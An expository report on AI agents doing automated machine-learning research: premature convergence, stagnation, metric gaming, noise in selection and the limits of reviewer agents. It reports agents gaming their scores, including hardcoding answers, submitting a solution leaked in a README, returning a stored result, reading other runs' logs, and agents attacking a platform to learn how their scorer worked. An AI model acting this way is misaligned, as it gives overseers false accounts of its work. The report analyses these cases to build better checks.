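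After 36 hours, one agent noticed that every model the team had trained depended on this collection, and started a new model from other data. The agent dropped the new data because it lowered the score on logic, then dropped a second alternative that also scored lower. By the fourth day, all four agents were refining one model. The collection may well have been the best choice, but these tests can't confirm it, because the new models were compared with one that the team had already been improving for a day and a half.

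Agents can also settle on a partner without good evidence. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents often committed to one partner after a few early signals, and in one setting they chose worse than a random rule. Choosing a partner is a different task from choosing a research direction, but both require an agent to keep trying options whose first results were poor.

Separate groups can protect an idea from this kind of crowding. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes Research City, a community of about ten thousand agents. Several laboratories there that had never exchanged messages tested the same claim and reached different answers. The community recorded the disagreement and opened a new call for proposals to settle it. If the laboratories had read one another's results first, the later ones might have accepted the earliest answer.

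### Stagnation and repeated dead ends at Amazon

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of automated research on Amazon's book recommendations. The work built on AutoResearch, Andrej Karpathy's short program in which an agent edits a training script, runs it and keeps the edit if the score improves.

Their System A learned which books to recommend together. Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several processors, and three agents divided the work:

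- The **Researcher** writes a complete training script.
- The **Code Fixer** repairs the script before it runs. In its first use, it corrected 14 faults, one of which would have wasted more than ten hours.
- The **Criticizer** acts only when the best score has risen by less than 8% over five experiments. It then writes a few sentences that suggest a different region to search.

The team tried other waiting periods for the Criticizer. When it waited for three experiments, it reacted to noise, and when it waited for eight, the system had already wasted too much computing time.

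The Criticizer was added in response to stagnation, in which an agent keeps making small changes whose effects are no larger than noise. At one point, the Researcher spent five experiments combining compressed descriptions of the books, with shrinking gains. The Criticizer wrote that the problem lay in the input data, not the model, and told the Researcher to build descriptions from the books that customers buy together. Over the next three experiments, the score (the share of cases in which a customer's next purchase was among the six books closest to the previous one) rose from 5.48% to 5.98%.

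| Setup | Best score |
|---|---|
| Engineers' version | 3.79% |
| Researcher, changing settings only | 3.73% |
| Researcher, rewriting the whole script | 4.17% |
| Researcher and Code Fixer | 5.48% |
| Researcher, Code Fixer and Criticizer | 6.90% |

The table doesn't isolate what each agent contributed, because the team added the agents one after another and each stage began with the discoveries of the previous one. The final score comes from the most favourable of 11 evaluation dates. The average across all 11 was 6.18%, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points, so some of the 0.50-point rise after the Criticizer's advice could be noise. That average is still 1.63 times the engineers' score, so the overall improvement is more convincing than the effect of any one agent.

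Amazon's agents also made the opposite mistake and returned to ideas that had clearly failed. The clearest case was in System B, which sorted books into groups and had only one agent. The agent had instructions not to retry training for 100 epochs (passes through the data), because this caused overfitting, where the model fits its training data too closely. It retried this at least six times, each time reasoning that the circumstances had changed. Chandran and colleagues call this memory decay. The three-agent system lost about five experiments in the same way, or roughly 45 to 95 hours at 9 to 19 hours each.

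Written instructions reduced the repetition but did not stop it. The agent's excuse for repeating a test is sometimes valid, because a setting that fails with one training recipe may work with another. To judge whether a retest is worthwhile, an agent needs to know the conditions under which the earlier test failed and what has changed since.

### Parallel teams and a list of failures

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) combines several remedies. The system normally has three analyst agents, which propose experiments, and six experiment agents, which run them. The agents form teams around different directions, criticise one another's proposals and write all results to a shared memory. Analysts look for directions that nobody has tested. Each team also keeps a list of dead ends, recording the change in score and the reason for rejection for each one. If a team's last ten or so experiments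 have brought no improvement, the agents discuss the results again and may form new teams.

The researchers compared this system with a single agent running Karpathy's program. Both tried to improve the training of a small language model, measured in bits per byte, where lower is better. They started from a recipe that AutoScientists had already improved and received the same list of dead ends:

| | AutoScientists | Single agent |
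|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 93 | 100 |
| Accepted improvements | 7 | 0 |
| Starting score | 0.9777 | 0.9777 |
| Best score among its own experiments | 0.9730 | 0.9783 |

One of the seven improvements was only a new measurement of the starting recipe's noise. The first real improvement changed the order of a normalization step, a change the single agent never proposed in its 100 attempts. This is unusually direct evidence that the single agent missed a working idea. Both systems had the list of dead ends, so the list can't explain the difference.

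A comparison on another task makes it less likely that the advantage was luck. Over three runs each, AutoScientists averaged a correlation of 0.838 with measured protein properties and the single agent averaged 0.809, with a spread of 0.006 or less within each group. Both systems ran the same number of experiments, but AutoScientists used more tokens, so some of its advantage may come from more reasoning per experiment.

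The team also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Sharing helped a lot on a task about communication between cells, where agents that shared nothing scored 0.435 and the full system scored 0.924. It helped very little on a drug-safety task, where the scores were 0.853 and 0.867. On that task, the agents that shared nothing also did better than versions that shared results but lacked analysts, comments or flexible teams. The tests don't show how much the list of dead ends contributed, because the agents that shared nothing lost the list, the common results and the comments together.

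AutoScientists reruns an apparent improvement with a second random starting point if the gain is small enough to be noise. This protects against false successes, but it can make a pipeline more likely to drop a useful change too early. If every change in the running example had to pass the 1.64-point threshold twice, the useful one would be kept only 7% of the time.

A team can also be redirected too early. Suppose a team in the running example is in an excellent region, where every change it tries adds 1 point. Its first five tests would still all fail 22% of the time, and its first ten would all fail 5% of the time. Waiting longer before redirecting the team makes this mistake less likely, but wastes more tests when the direction really is exhausted.

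### Recording the strength of a negative result

*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) proposes a shared memory of failed hypotheses, abandoned methods and unexplained results. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that agents particularly need such a memory, because agents built on similar models are likely to waste resources on the same dead ends.

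Such a memory can do harm if it records only that an idea failed. In the running example, a measured gain of x points multiplies the odds that a change is useful by

e^(x − 0.5)

This factor is the likelihood of the measurement if the change added 1 point, divided by its likelihood if the change added nothing. A measured gain of 0.9 points multiplies the odds by about 1.5, which raises the chance that the change is useful from 5% to about 7%. A measured loss of 1 point lowers the chance to about 1%. Both changes miss the threshold and would appear on the list as failures, although the first looks more promising than before the test.

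A pipeline that stores the measured gains can use them to decide what to reopen. Suppose it gives some changes four more runs and accepts those whose new average exceeds 0.82 points. It could retest only the changes that passed the first test, or every change that gained more than 0.5 points:

| | Retest gains above 1.64 | Retest gains above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of runs | 25 | 46 |
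| Accepts the useful change | 17% | 44% |
| Accepts at least one useless change | 5% | 26% |

The more generous rule finds the useful change more than twice as often, but needs almost twice as many runs and accepts more useless changes. Whether the rule is worth using depends on the resources an experiment requires and how much later work will rely on the result.

*Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) describes a memory that could support such a rule. Every hypothesis starts with a confidence of 0.5, and each piece of evidence raises or lowers it. The system labels a hypothesis "refuted" only below 0.25 and "confirmed" only above 0.75, so a weak negative result can leave a hypothesis uncertain instead of refuting it. The memory also stores the strength of each piece of evidence, the agent that supplied it, and the result that would count against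 the hypothesis.

*Epi* (2026) takes a less numerical approach. Its agent keeps the code and evidence for each alternative on a separate branch and records why it abandoned each dead end. An independent reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the agent's interpretation, and the agent can use this assessment when deciding whether to return to a branch.

There is less evidence that agents recover once a wrong entry is in memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, examines two research systems that store failed directions, DeepScientist and EvoScientist. Neither tests whether its research recovers when a stored finding turns out to be wrong. Agents choose later experiments based on earlier entries, so removing a false entry does not restore the experiments it discouraged.

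### How well agents choose experiments

Some evidence about agents' choices is more favourable. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose machine-learning experiments when another agent does the coding. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A Coder agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs it and writes a report, and the Researcher then picks the next experiment. Each run has 40 hours of computing time on one processor.

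The benchmark has eight tasks, and 24 human experts worked under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, so it needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same score. The size of the advantage is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

The experts were still better at deciding whether a result was significant. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured the noise in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that noise. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. It also rarely abandoned an idea partway through an experiment, because it bundled several training runs together. An agent can therefore choose good experiments on average but judge individual results poorly.

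Splitting the work between two agents did not measurably reduce efficiency. Opus 4.8 reached 84% of the experts' efficiency as the Researcher in the two-agent setup and 80% when it did all the work itself. The single agent was slightly more likely to act on noise in its validation scores.

Opus 4.8's efficiency on TasteVal was close to the experts', but the same model gave up quickly in the two open-ended studies. The difference probably has much to do with the task. TasteVal provides a fixed problem and a fast, low-noise score, so an agent can soon see whether a direction is improving. In the open-ended studies, the agents had to decide for themselves what counted as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two other models, Opus 5.0 and Opus 4.5, fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks.

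## How agents raise the score without doing the science

The fast, low-noise score in TasteVal probably helped its agents, but a score can also lead a pipeline to wrong conclusions. Goodhart's law, which comes from a 1975 idea by the British economist Charles Goodhart, states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In automated research, this often takes the form of metric gaming, where an agent raises a score without doing the work or gaining the quality the score should measure.

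A score can fail to reflect its goal in three ways. Selection on noise happens when a pipeline keeps the highest of many scores, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. A proxy is overstretched when an agent optimizes it beyond the range in which it tracks the real goal. Grader exploitation means getting a high score without doing the task, such as by copying the answers. Only grader exploitation looks like cheating, and a pipeline can select on noise even if every agent in it is honest and careful.

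### How much luck the best result contains

In the running example, 19 of the 20 changes do nothing, so their measured gains are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the pipeline keeps the best of the 19, that change has an average measured gain of

∫ x · 19 φ(x) Φ(x)^18 dx ≈ 1.84 points

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a single gain falls below x. The product covers the cases in which one of the 19 gains lands at x and the other 18 fall below it. On average, the best of the 19 useless changes appears to add 1.84 points, more than the threshold of 1.64. The earlier figure of 2.1 points was higher because it covered only useless changes that passed. If an agent reruns the best change, the expected gain is zero because the new noise is independent of the choice.

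The gap between the recorded gain and the true one grows with the number of attempts:

| Useless changes tested | Average measured gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 19 | 1.84 |
| 171 (nine agents with 19 each) | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Adding agents makes the winning score less trustworthy unless someone measures the winner again. The inflation in that score grows more slowly as tests are added, and going from 19 tests to 1,000 adds only 1.4 points.

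The log of such a search can look like steady progress. Suppose a loop like Karpathy's AutoResearch, which keeps an edit only if the score improves, makes 100 edits that have no effect, so the scores differ only by noise. If the baseline is the first measurement, the second has a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the third 1 in 3, and so on. These chances add up to 4.2 by the 101st measurement, so the log would show about four improvements on average.

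Later agents inherit the lucky figure as their baseline. Suppose the shared memory records a gain of 1.84 points for a change that does nothing, and another agent tests a new change that truly adds 1 point. To beat the record, the new change needs 0.84 points of good luck, which happens 20% of the time. It would beat an accurate baseline 84% of the time, and a single fresh run of the baseline 76% of the time. A useless change would also beat an accurate baseline half the time, so the pipeline still needs a threshold. But an inflated baseline makes the pipeline discard real improvements, and any change that beats that baseline probably had a lucky run too.

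### When more searching stops helping

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that suffered from unreliable scores. Eight agents worked in parallel on machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle and shared a database of candidate solutions. A control program picked promising candidates for the agents to improve.

In one version, the agents split the data in their own ways and reported their own scores. This version ranked above 56.8% of the competition entries after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72, so two more days of searching did not improve the result. In the other version, the control program used one fixed split for every candidate, hid the correct answers and calculated all the scores. It also kept a separate tenth of the labelled data for choosing the final solution. This version ranked above 71.8% of entries after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72.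 The paper credits the new scoring with gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, slightly less than the differences between these figures.

Earlier researchers had blamed such stagnation on overfitting, in which the search adapts to quirks of its validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think noise was the main cause. Choosing the final solution by its score on the search data worked almost as well as choosing it by its score on unseen data, which would be surprising if the agents had heavily overfit the search data. When agents scored themselves, a high score sometimes came from a lucky split of the data and sometimes from a bug. One bug produced perfect validation scores on any split, so no later solution could beat them.

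Selecting by validation score does little harm when the noise in the scores is small compared with the gains. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had single agents improve models on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds. The agents saw their validation scores but not the validation data. Scores on a holdout set hidden from the agents rose along with the validation scores on all eight datasets.

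The validation sets for classification held 5,000 to 50,000 examples. At 90% accuracy, sampling noise is about 0.4 points for the smallest set and 0.1 for the largest, so an agent that keeps its best score gains little from chance. The running example assumes noise as large as the effect, which may happen when the test set is small or training runs differ widely. Bertran and colleagues also note that in earlier studies of heavily reused public benchmarks, most gains carried over to new test data. Trying many ideas against one benchmark is therefore not enough to make a result false, and a reader needs to know the size of the noise as well as the number of attempts.

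### Amazon's coherent but unusable book groups

Repeating a measurement doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. At Amazon, Chandran and colleagues saw this in System B, where a single agent tuned a model that sorted books into groups by giving each book a sequence of codes. Books with the same first code form a broad group, and those that also share the second code form a narrower group within it.

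The main score was weighted coherence:

0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarity between books in the same group at the first, second and third levels. The agent found it could raise this score by enlarging the codebook, the set of codes available at each level. More codes divide the books into more, smaller groups, and books in a small group tend to be more alike.

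Suppose there are 5 million books. With 64 codes per level, the third level has 64³ = 262,144 possible groups, or about 19 books for each. With 256 codes per level, it has 16.8 million possible groups, more than three for every book. Many books would then be alone in their group, which contains no dissimilar books but is useless for browsing. In Amazon's system, the groups at deeper levels did end up containing single books.

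The team limited the number of levels and added a measure of how usable the groups were. Runs now had to meet three criteria: coherence, genre purity and median group size. The best coherence score was 0.735, 2.1 times that of the engineers' version, but none of the 15 runs, which together included more than 150 experiments, met all three criteria.

Chandran and colleagues conclude that the criteria conflict and that tuning can't resolve the conflict, and a researcher then designed a solution outside the model. Their conclusion may well be right, but 15 failed runs can't prove it, just as six failed signals couldn't prove that no detector for TabPFN would work. The targets may also have been unrealistic, a possibility the agent never raised because it treated the metric as given.

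As one of their precautions against gaming, Chandran and colleagues let the agent read its scores but not change the code that calculated them. This restriction did not prevent any of this, because the agent's groups really were more coherent and it didn't need to tamper with the code.

### Two answers that skipped the task

Two agents in AutoResearchEval, each working alone, did skip the work. Fei and colleagues classed both runs as invalid.

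In one task, an agent had to learn to solve differential equations from training examples, and it was scored on its error on new inputs. For one equation, the task's README happened to state the exact solution, sin(πx). The agent checked that this formula fitted the equation's boundary conditions and submitted it. It trained no model and never opened the training data, but its error was close to zero. On a second equation, it again used a known formula instead of the data. The mathematics was correct, but the agent had not learned to solve the equations from examples, as the task required.

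The other task concerned quantum error correction, which protects quantum computers from faults. The agent had to search for the pattern of adjustments to an error-correcting code that gave the fewest errors. It submitted a program that contained a real search, but the search was off by default. During scoring, the program returned a stored pattern.

A note in the code described both the stored answer and the switch, so the agent hid nothing. An earlier session had probably found the pattern through a real search, so the answer may have been a fair result of the method. But a writer agent that saw only the score would describe a search the scored program never ran. A later agent that changed the problem and reran the program would still get the old answer.

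The task's designers made the first of these shortcuts easy by accidentally leaving the solution in the README. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) shows the behaviour developing after a similar accident. Two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex running GPT-5.5, worked separately on a program to find Quran verses in error-prone transcripts of recitations and split each transcript by verse. Each agent had three runs of at most an hour or 30 experiments. The score was the sum of three error rates, and an empty program scored 2.

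The team scored the programs on the same 258 recordings that the agents could see. After a mistake, the failure report also printed the correct verse numbers.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Average final score (lower is better) | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Experiments per run | 12 to 13 | 16 to 30 |
| Verse numbers written into the final program | 0 | 19 to 41 |

Claude Code and Codex invented much the same general method, and after 13 experiments Codex was only modestly ahead. Claude Code then stopped, but Codex continued and wrote answers for individual recordings into its program, including one that matched a single garbled transcript to its verse. The instructions didn't forbid this, and Codex won by a factor of ten on score alone.

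Agents can also try to find out how the grader works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, according to an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

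### Tasks without a supplied score

Leaving out the score doesn't solve the problem, because an agent then has to decide for itself what counts as better. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, using software for studying fruit fly behaviour. The pipeline has seven stages, from following flies in a video to testing whether stimulating certain neurons changes how the flies walk. Single agents built the stages, either one at a time or all together.

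In the tracking stage, the agents had to follow several flies through a video without being given correct answers or a measure of success. None of the 12 attempts passed. Eight attempts produced more than one version. In six of those, the agent did not submit its best version, and in four it submitted one worse than its first. The agents often looked at images of their results, as a scientist would, but seldom fixed the errors the images showed. In one submitted solution, the marked positions missed the flies, and many had no fly near them.

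Agents did much better on tasks that came with labelled data and a score, such as locating 21 points on each fly's body. In every attempt with several versions, the last version was better than the first, and in 9 of 11 the agent submitted its best version.

The missing score doesn't explain the whole difference, since tracking flies that hide one another is also harder. Even without a score, agents usually calculated features of the flies' movement correctly, because the task gave them exact equations. An agent seems to need either a measure of success or a precise description of the result. Horstmann and colleagues found that adding explicit targets to the instructions helped agents monitor their own work.

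An agent that invents its own criterion may pick one it can't fail. In AutoResearchEval, where most tasks had no numerical target, the judge found circular tests or similar shortcuts in 69.0% of runs. In 44.6%, no likely result could meet the condition the agent had set for refuting its hypothesis.

Giving an agent a score doesn't guarantee that it will spend its effort sensibly either. Another AutoResearchEval agent had six problems to solve, and its score was the average improvement over a reference method. It noted that one problem, at −12.1, was lowering the average. After one failed attempt to fix it, the agent spent its remaining effort raising a different problem from 0.38 to 0.79, which added only 0.07 to the average. This was poor judgment rather than gaming, since a small improvement on the worst problem would have raised the score more.

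### Several measures and a final test

Using several measures makes it harder for an agent to succeed by improving one measure at the expense of the others. At Amazon, the additional measures exposed the problem with large codebooks and partly prevented the agent from using them to raise its score. In a later phase of the project, the best coherence score fell from 0.692 to 0.633, partly because the genre requirement kept the agent from making up for lost coherence by adding codes.

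The pipeline has to decide how to combine the measures before it sees the results. In the running example, a pipeline that reports the better of two independent benchmarks accepts at least one useless change 86% of the time. Requiring a change to pass on both lowers this to about 5%, but the useful change then passes only 7% of the time. An agent can also ignore the measures it receives, as AI Scientist-v2 did when it used its training loss instead.

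A final test set that plays no part in the agents' choices removes the bias from selecting on noise. On this set, the best of the 19 useless changes would show no improvement on average, though any single result would still contain noise.

The test set offers protection only if agents use it once. If they see the result and try again, it becomes a second validation set.

Askarbekuly and colleagues repeated their study, giving the agents 151 recordings to work on and holding back 107 for a test. They also removed the correct answers from the failure reports, told both agents about the test and isolated the runs from one another. This time Codex wrote no verse numbers into its programs. Because the team made all four changes together, the effect of the held-back test alone is unknown.

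Codex's average error on the test was 0.251 and Claude Code's was 0.121, but Codex did worse only because of a single recording. Only two of the test recordings contained something other than Quran recitation, so mistaking one of them for a recitation added half a point to the error on that part of the score. Without that part, Codex did better, with 0.085 against 0.121. Codex had memorised answers in the first study, yet it produced the better general method in the second. A gamed score can therefore hide good work as well as bad, and an overall score can hide which part of it accounts for the difference between agents.

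Askarbekuly and colleagues then used the test results to choose the program that went into production. They acknowledge that its test error of 0.079 is no longer an independent estimate. The hand-built program it replaced had an error of 0.760, but 0.5 of that came from one misjudged recording. Without that 0.5, the new program's error is still much lower, at 0.079 compared with about 0.26.

### Giving agents less feedback

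A pipeline that doesn't have new test data for every decision can reveal less to its agents about the data it has. Bertran and colleagues told some agents after each attempt only whether the new model had beaten the best so far. On the holdout data for all eight datasets, these agents matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw full scores.

One-bit feedback also limits how far the agents can fool themselves. If the feedback could have taken only N different forms, the agent could have ended up with at most N different models. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap between a model's validation error and its true error is then no larger than

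√( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of validation examples. The number of possible models enters only through its logarithm, so even a very large N does limited damage. Suppose that an agent makes up to 50 attempts and improves on its best model up to seven times. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 attempts in about 14 million ways. With 5,000 validation examples and a 5% risk of error shared among the seven improvements, the bound for the last one is 4.7 percentage points. This is too loose to confirm a gain of 1 point. But it holds however the agent chooses its attempts, provided that nothing else about the validation data reaches it.

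Fresh data and limited feedback help against only some kinds of gaming. AutoResearchEval scored the formula sin(πx) on new inputs, but the formula is as correct for those as for the old ones. The stored error-correction pattern would also do well in any fair test of the pattern. Amazon's tiny groups would probably look just as coherent with a new set of books.

### Checks outside the agents' control

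The remedies above fail if agents can access the test data or the scoring. Hambardzumyan and colleagues had the control program do the scoring in a separate environment. To do this, they held back a fifth of the labelled data, which the agents could no longer use for training.

Instructions alone may not keep agents away from information that helps them. While preparing the second Quran study, Askarbekuly and colleagues found that Codex, in one run, had used a shared version history to read old logs and another agent's unfinished solution. Claude Code twice saved advice for "future runs" in its long-term memory. No instruction prohibited either behavior. The team threw out the affected Codex run and gave each later run a fresh copy of the files, with no history, logs or test data.

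A pipeline with a shared memory can't fully isolate its agents from one another, because they are supposed to read one another's work. If one agent learns a test answer, all the others may soon have it. The pipeline therefore has to keep the test data out of reach of every agent, including the coordinator.

A fresh agent can also check whether a gain depends on the validation data. To encourage overfitting, Bertran and colleagues let agents read the validation examples and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". The validation score reached a new best 102 times, and in 38 of those cases it was more than 10% better than the holdout score. The agents had often trained on the validation examples. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce each result from the training data and a description of the method no longer than 128 tokens. It failed to match the validation score in all 38 inflated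 cases and in 6 of the other 64.

This check works because the details of thousands of validation examples don't fit into a short description. It would probably miss a leaked formula, which is short enough to include. An agent told to submit sin(πx) would reproduce the near-perfect score.

### Whether every new score becomes a target

Fei and colleagues object that adding a score "just creates a new target to game". In their tasks with a numerical target, agents could raise the number without doing the work, and in the open-ended tasks, agents picked easier measures or tests. The researchers want something outside the run to check whether the method supports the conclusion.

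The Quran study supports part of this objection. After the redesign, two of the three Codex runs still reduced their error on the visible recordings to below 0.01, while their error on the test recordings was about 0.08. The agent was still optimising the visible error, but no longer by memorising answers, and the extra tuning did no apparent harm to its test results.

The objection is strongest when agents see their score after every attempt. A score they never see can't guide their next edit, but it can still influence the people who run the pipeline. If a team changes its agents' instructions whenever a hidden check fails and keeps the first version that passes, it is selecting on that check, and some versions will pass by luck. The team therefore needs new test data from time to time, even if no agent has ever seen the old data.

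Secrecy also can't make a score measure the right thing. The scores in AutoResearchEval measured only how accurate the answers were, so someone had to read the code to find out whether the agent had opened the training data or run its search.

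## When reviewer agents catch errors and when they miss them

A reviewer agent criticises other agents' work from inside the pipeline or research community. In the quantum error correction task, a reviewer that received only the report and the score would probably have approved the result, but one that opened the program would have seen the note about the stored answer.

### What a reviewer can see and do

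Suppose that, in the running example, the writer drafts a paper about a change that gained 2.1 points but in truth does nothing. What a reviewer can find out depends on what it receives:

| The reviewer has | What it can find out |
|---|---|
| The draft | The gain comes from a single run, if the draft still mentions this |
| The draft and the record | The pipeline also tested 19 other changes, and this was the best result |
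| The draft, the record and computing time | The gain disappears in new runs |

Catching an error helps only if someone acts on it. A reviewer that can only comment leaves the decision to the agent it criticises, and agents often leave in flaws they found themselves. A reviewer that can block keeps the claim out of the paper and the shared memory until someone resolves the objection. A reviewer that can redirect the work could order four more runs or tell the team to test something else. But giving a reviewer more power without more access to the work can do harm, because it will then stop work based on guesses.

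*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes that researchers submit a package that a machine can run, not just a PDF. Software would check whether the package is complete in form and whether its internal references point to things that exist. Further automatic checks would estimate whether the main claims reproduce, and human experts would judge significance and novelty.

### The Journal of Agent Research

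In the last week of the Society of AI Scientists project, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, which used agents as its referees and editor. According to Maier, the journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than 4 cents each.

In one trial, referees that saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 drafts. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, in response to text that disclosed the limitation. The journal's editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

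The referees objected to 11 of the 16 broken drafts, but also to 10 of the 16 that were not broken. If half of all drafts are broken, an objection from these referees raises the chance that a draft is broken from 50% to 11/21, or 52%, and no objection lowers it to 5/11, or 45%. The trial is small, so the true figures may be somewhat better or worse. Referees like these could also teach writer agents not to disclose weaknesses, because an author gains almost nothing by doing so.

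Text-only judges did no better. All 21 configurations tested failed a check against scrambled text, which a competent judge should easily distinguish from a paper. Maier gives no scores, so it's unclear how badly they failed.

The journal's best catches came about by accident. When the referees stopped because their credit had run out, the editor, also an agent, read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a gap between code and claim in all three:

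- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

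The editor did well because it read the code, though three papers are too few to estimate how often it would miss a gap or raise a false alarm. The withdrawal shows that a comment can be enough if the author acts on it. In the project's first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They may have been more willing to do so than the agents in AutoResearchEval because their community credited negative results as much as positive ones.

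### Turning criticisms into tests

Text-only criticism can still be useful as a list of things to test. A guest editor at the journal turned 276 referee criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data that the authors had deposited:

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Overturned the headline conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The labels carry some information, since major criticisms were more than twice as likely to overturn the headline. But about half of the major criticisms left it standing, and nearly a quarter of the criticisms that overturned it had the label "minor". An editor that rejected papers over every major criticism would therefore often be wrong, and one that ignored minor criticisms would miss serious errors. (The 49% is a share of criticisms, not of papers, as several criticisms may concern the same paper.)

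### Good manuscripts with weak experiments

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, compared the two kinds of review on 117 computer science papers. A single agent wrote each paper and did all the research for it. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public AI system, scored the manuscripts alone. Three agents then scored the same papers with read-only access to the code and logs, and the researchers checked by hand whether each paper matched its record. Both scores run from 0 to 10:

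| Author | Manuscript only | With code and logs | Papers that did not match their record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

A reviewer that saw only the manuscripts scored Claude Code's papers half a point higher than Codex's. Most of that lead disappeared once reviewers could see the code and logs. Kimi Code's papers on topics that needed a graphics processor scored 0.20 points higher than its other papers when the reviewer saw only the manuscript, but 0.50 points lower when reviewers could see the code and logs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write more polished papers in these well-established fields but have more trouble running the experiments correctly.

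The two kinds of review used different reviewers and guidelines, so better access does not entirely explain the lower scores. Codex's papers lost 0.42 points although few of them had mismatches, so the reviewers with better access may have been stricter.

The manuscript-only reviewer also had trouble telling accepted human papers from rejected ones. For 200 submissions to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, human reviewers scored accepted papers an average of 1.52 points higher than rejected ones, while the AI reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. It rated Claude Code's papers as good as the average human submission, but Zhang and colleagues judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a top conference.

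### Access that reviewers don't use

A reviewer agent may not use the tools it has. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The errors ranged from a flipped sign in a minor term to an abstract that contradicted the paper. For some of the twelve reviewer systems, the table shows the share of errors each one found. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one gave detailed instructions for checking each kind of error.

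| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7), short prompt | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7), long prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% |
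| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

The choice of model made the largest difference, about 50 percentage points with the same short prompt. Claude Code could run programs and download papers, but with the short prompt it only read the astrophysics papers and replied. It found fewer errors than the same model without tools. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 multi-line scripts.

Even then, Claude Code never opened any of the works that the astrophysics papers cited. Skepthical, the team's own group of reviewer agents, is required to retrieve cited works. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 26.7% for Claude Code. In machine learning, requiring retrieval gave no clear advantage, probably because the models had already learned that literature well in training.

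These detection rates apply to errors with a definite location, such as a wrong number or a misquoted source. The benchmark did not test whether reviewers notice a missing control or an interpretation that goes too far, which are closer to the most common failures in AutoResearchEval. A reviewer that finds 70% of planted errors may therefore find a much smaller share of the errors that matter most in a research pipeline.

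### Whether different model families help

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the author may share its blind spots, which is a reason to use a model from another company. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that Yuxiang Wei and colleagues tested a panel of eight model families on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. The panel's ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as those of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would, but all eight reviews together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had named.

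A simple formula shows how eight reviewers can be worth so few. If n reviewers make errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent reviewers. With n = 8 and r = 0.28, this gives 2.7. Even an unlimited number of such reviewers would be worth only 1/0.28, or about 3.6. (Applying this to Wei's panel assumes that one model is as accurate as one human and that humans err independently, so 0.28 is only a rough guide.)

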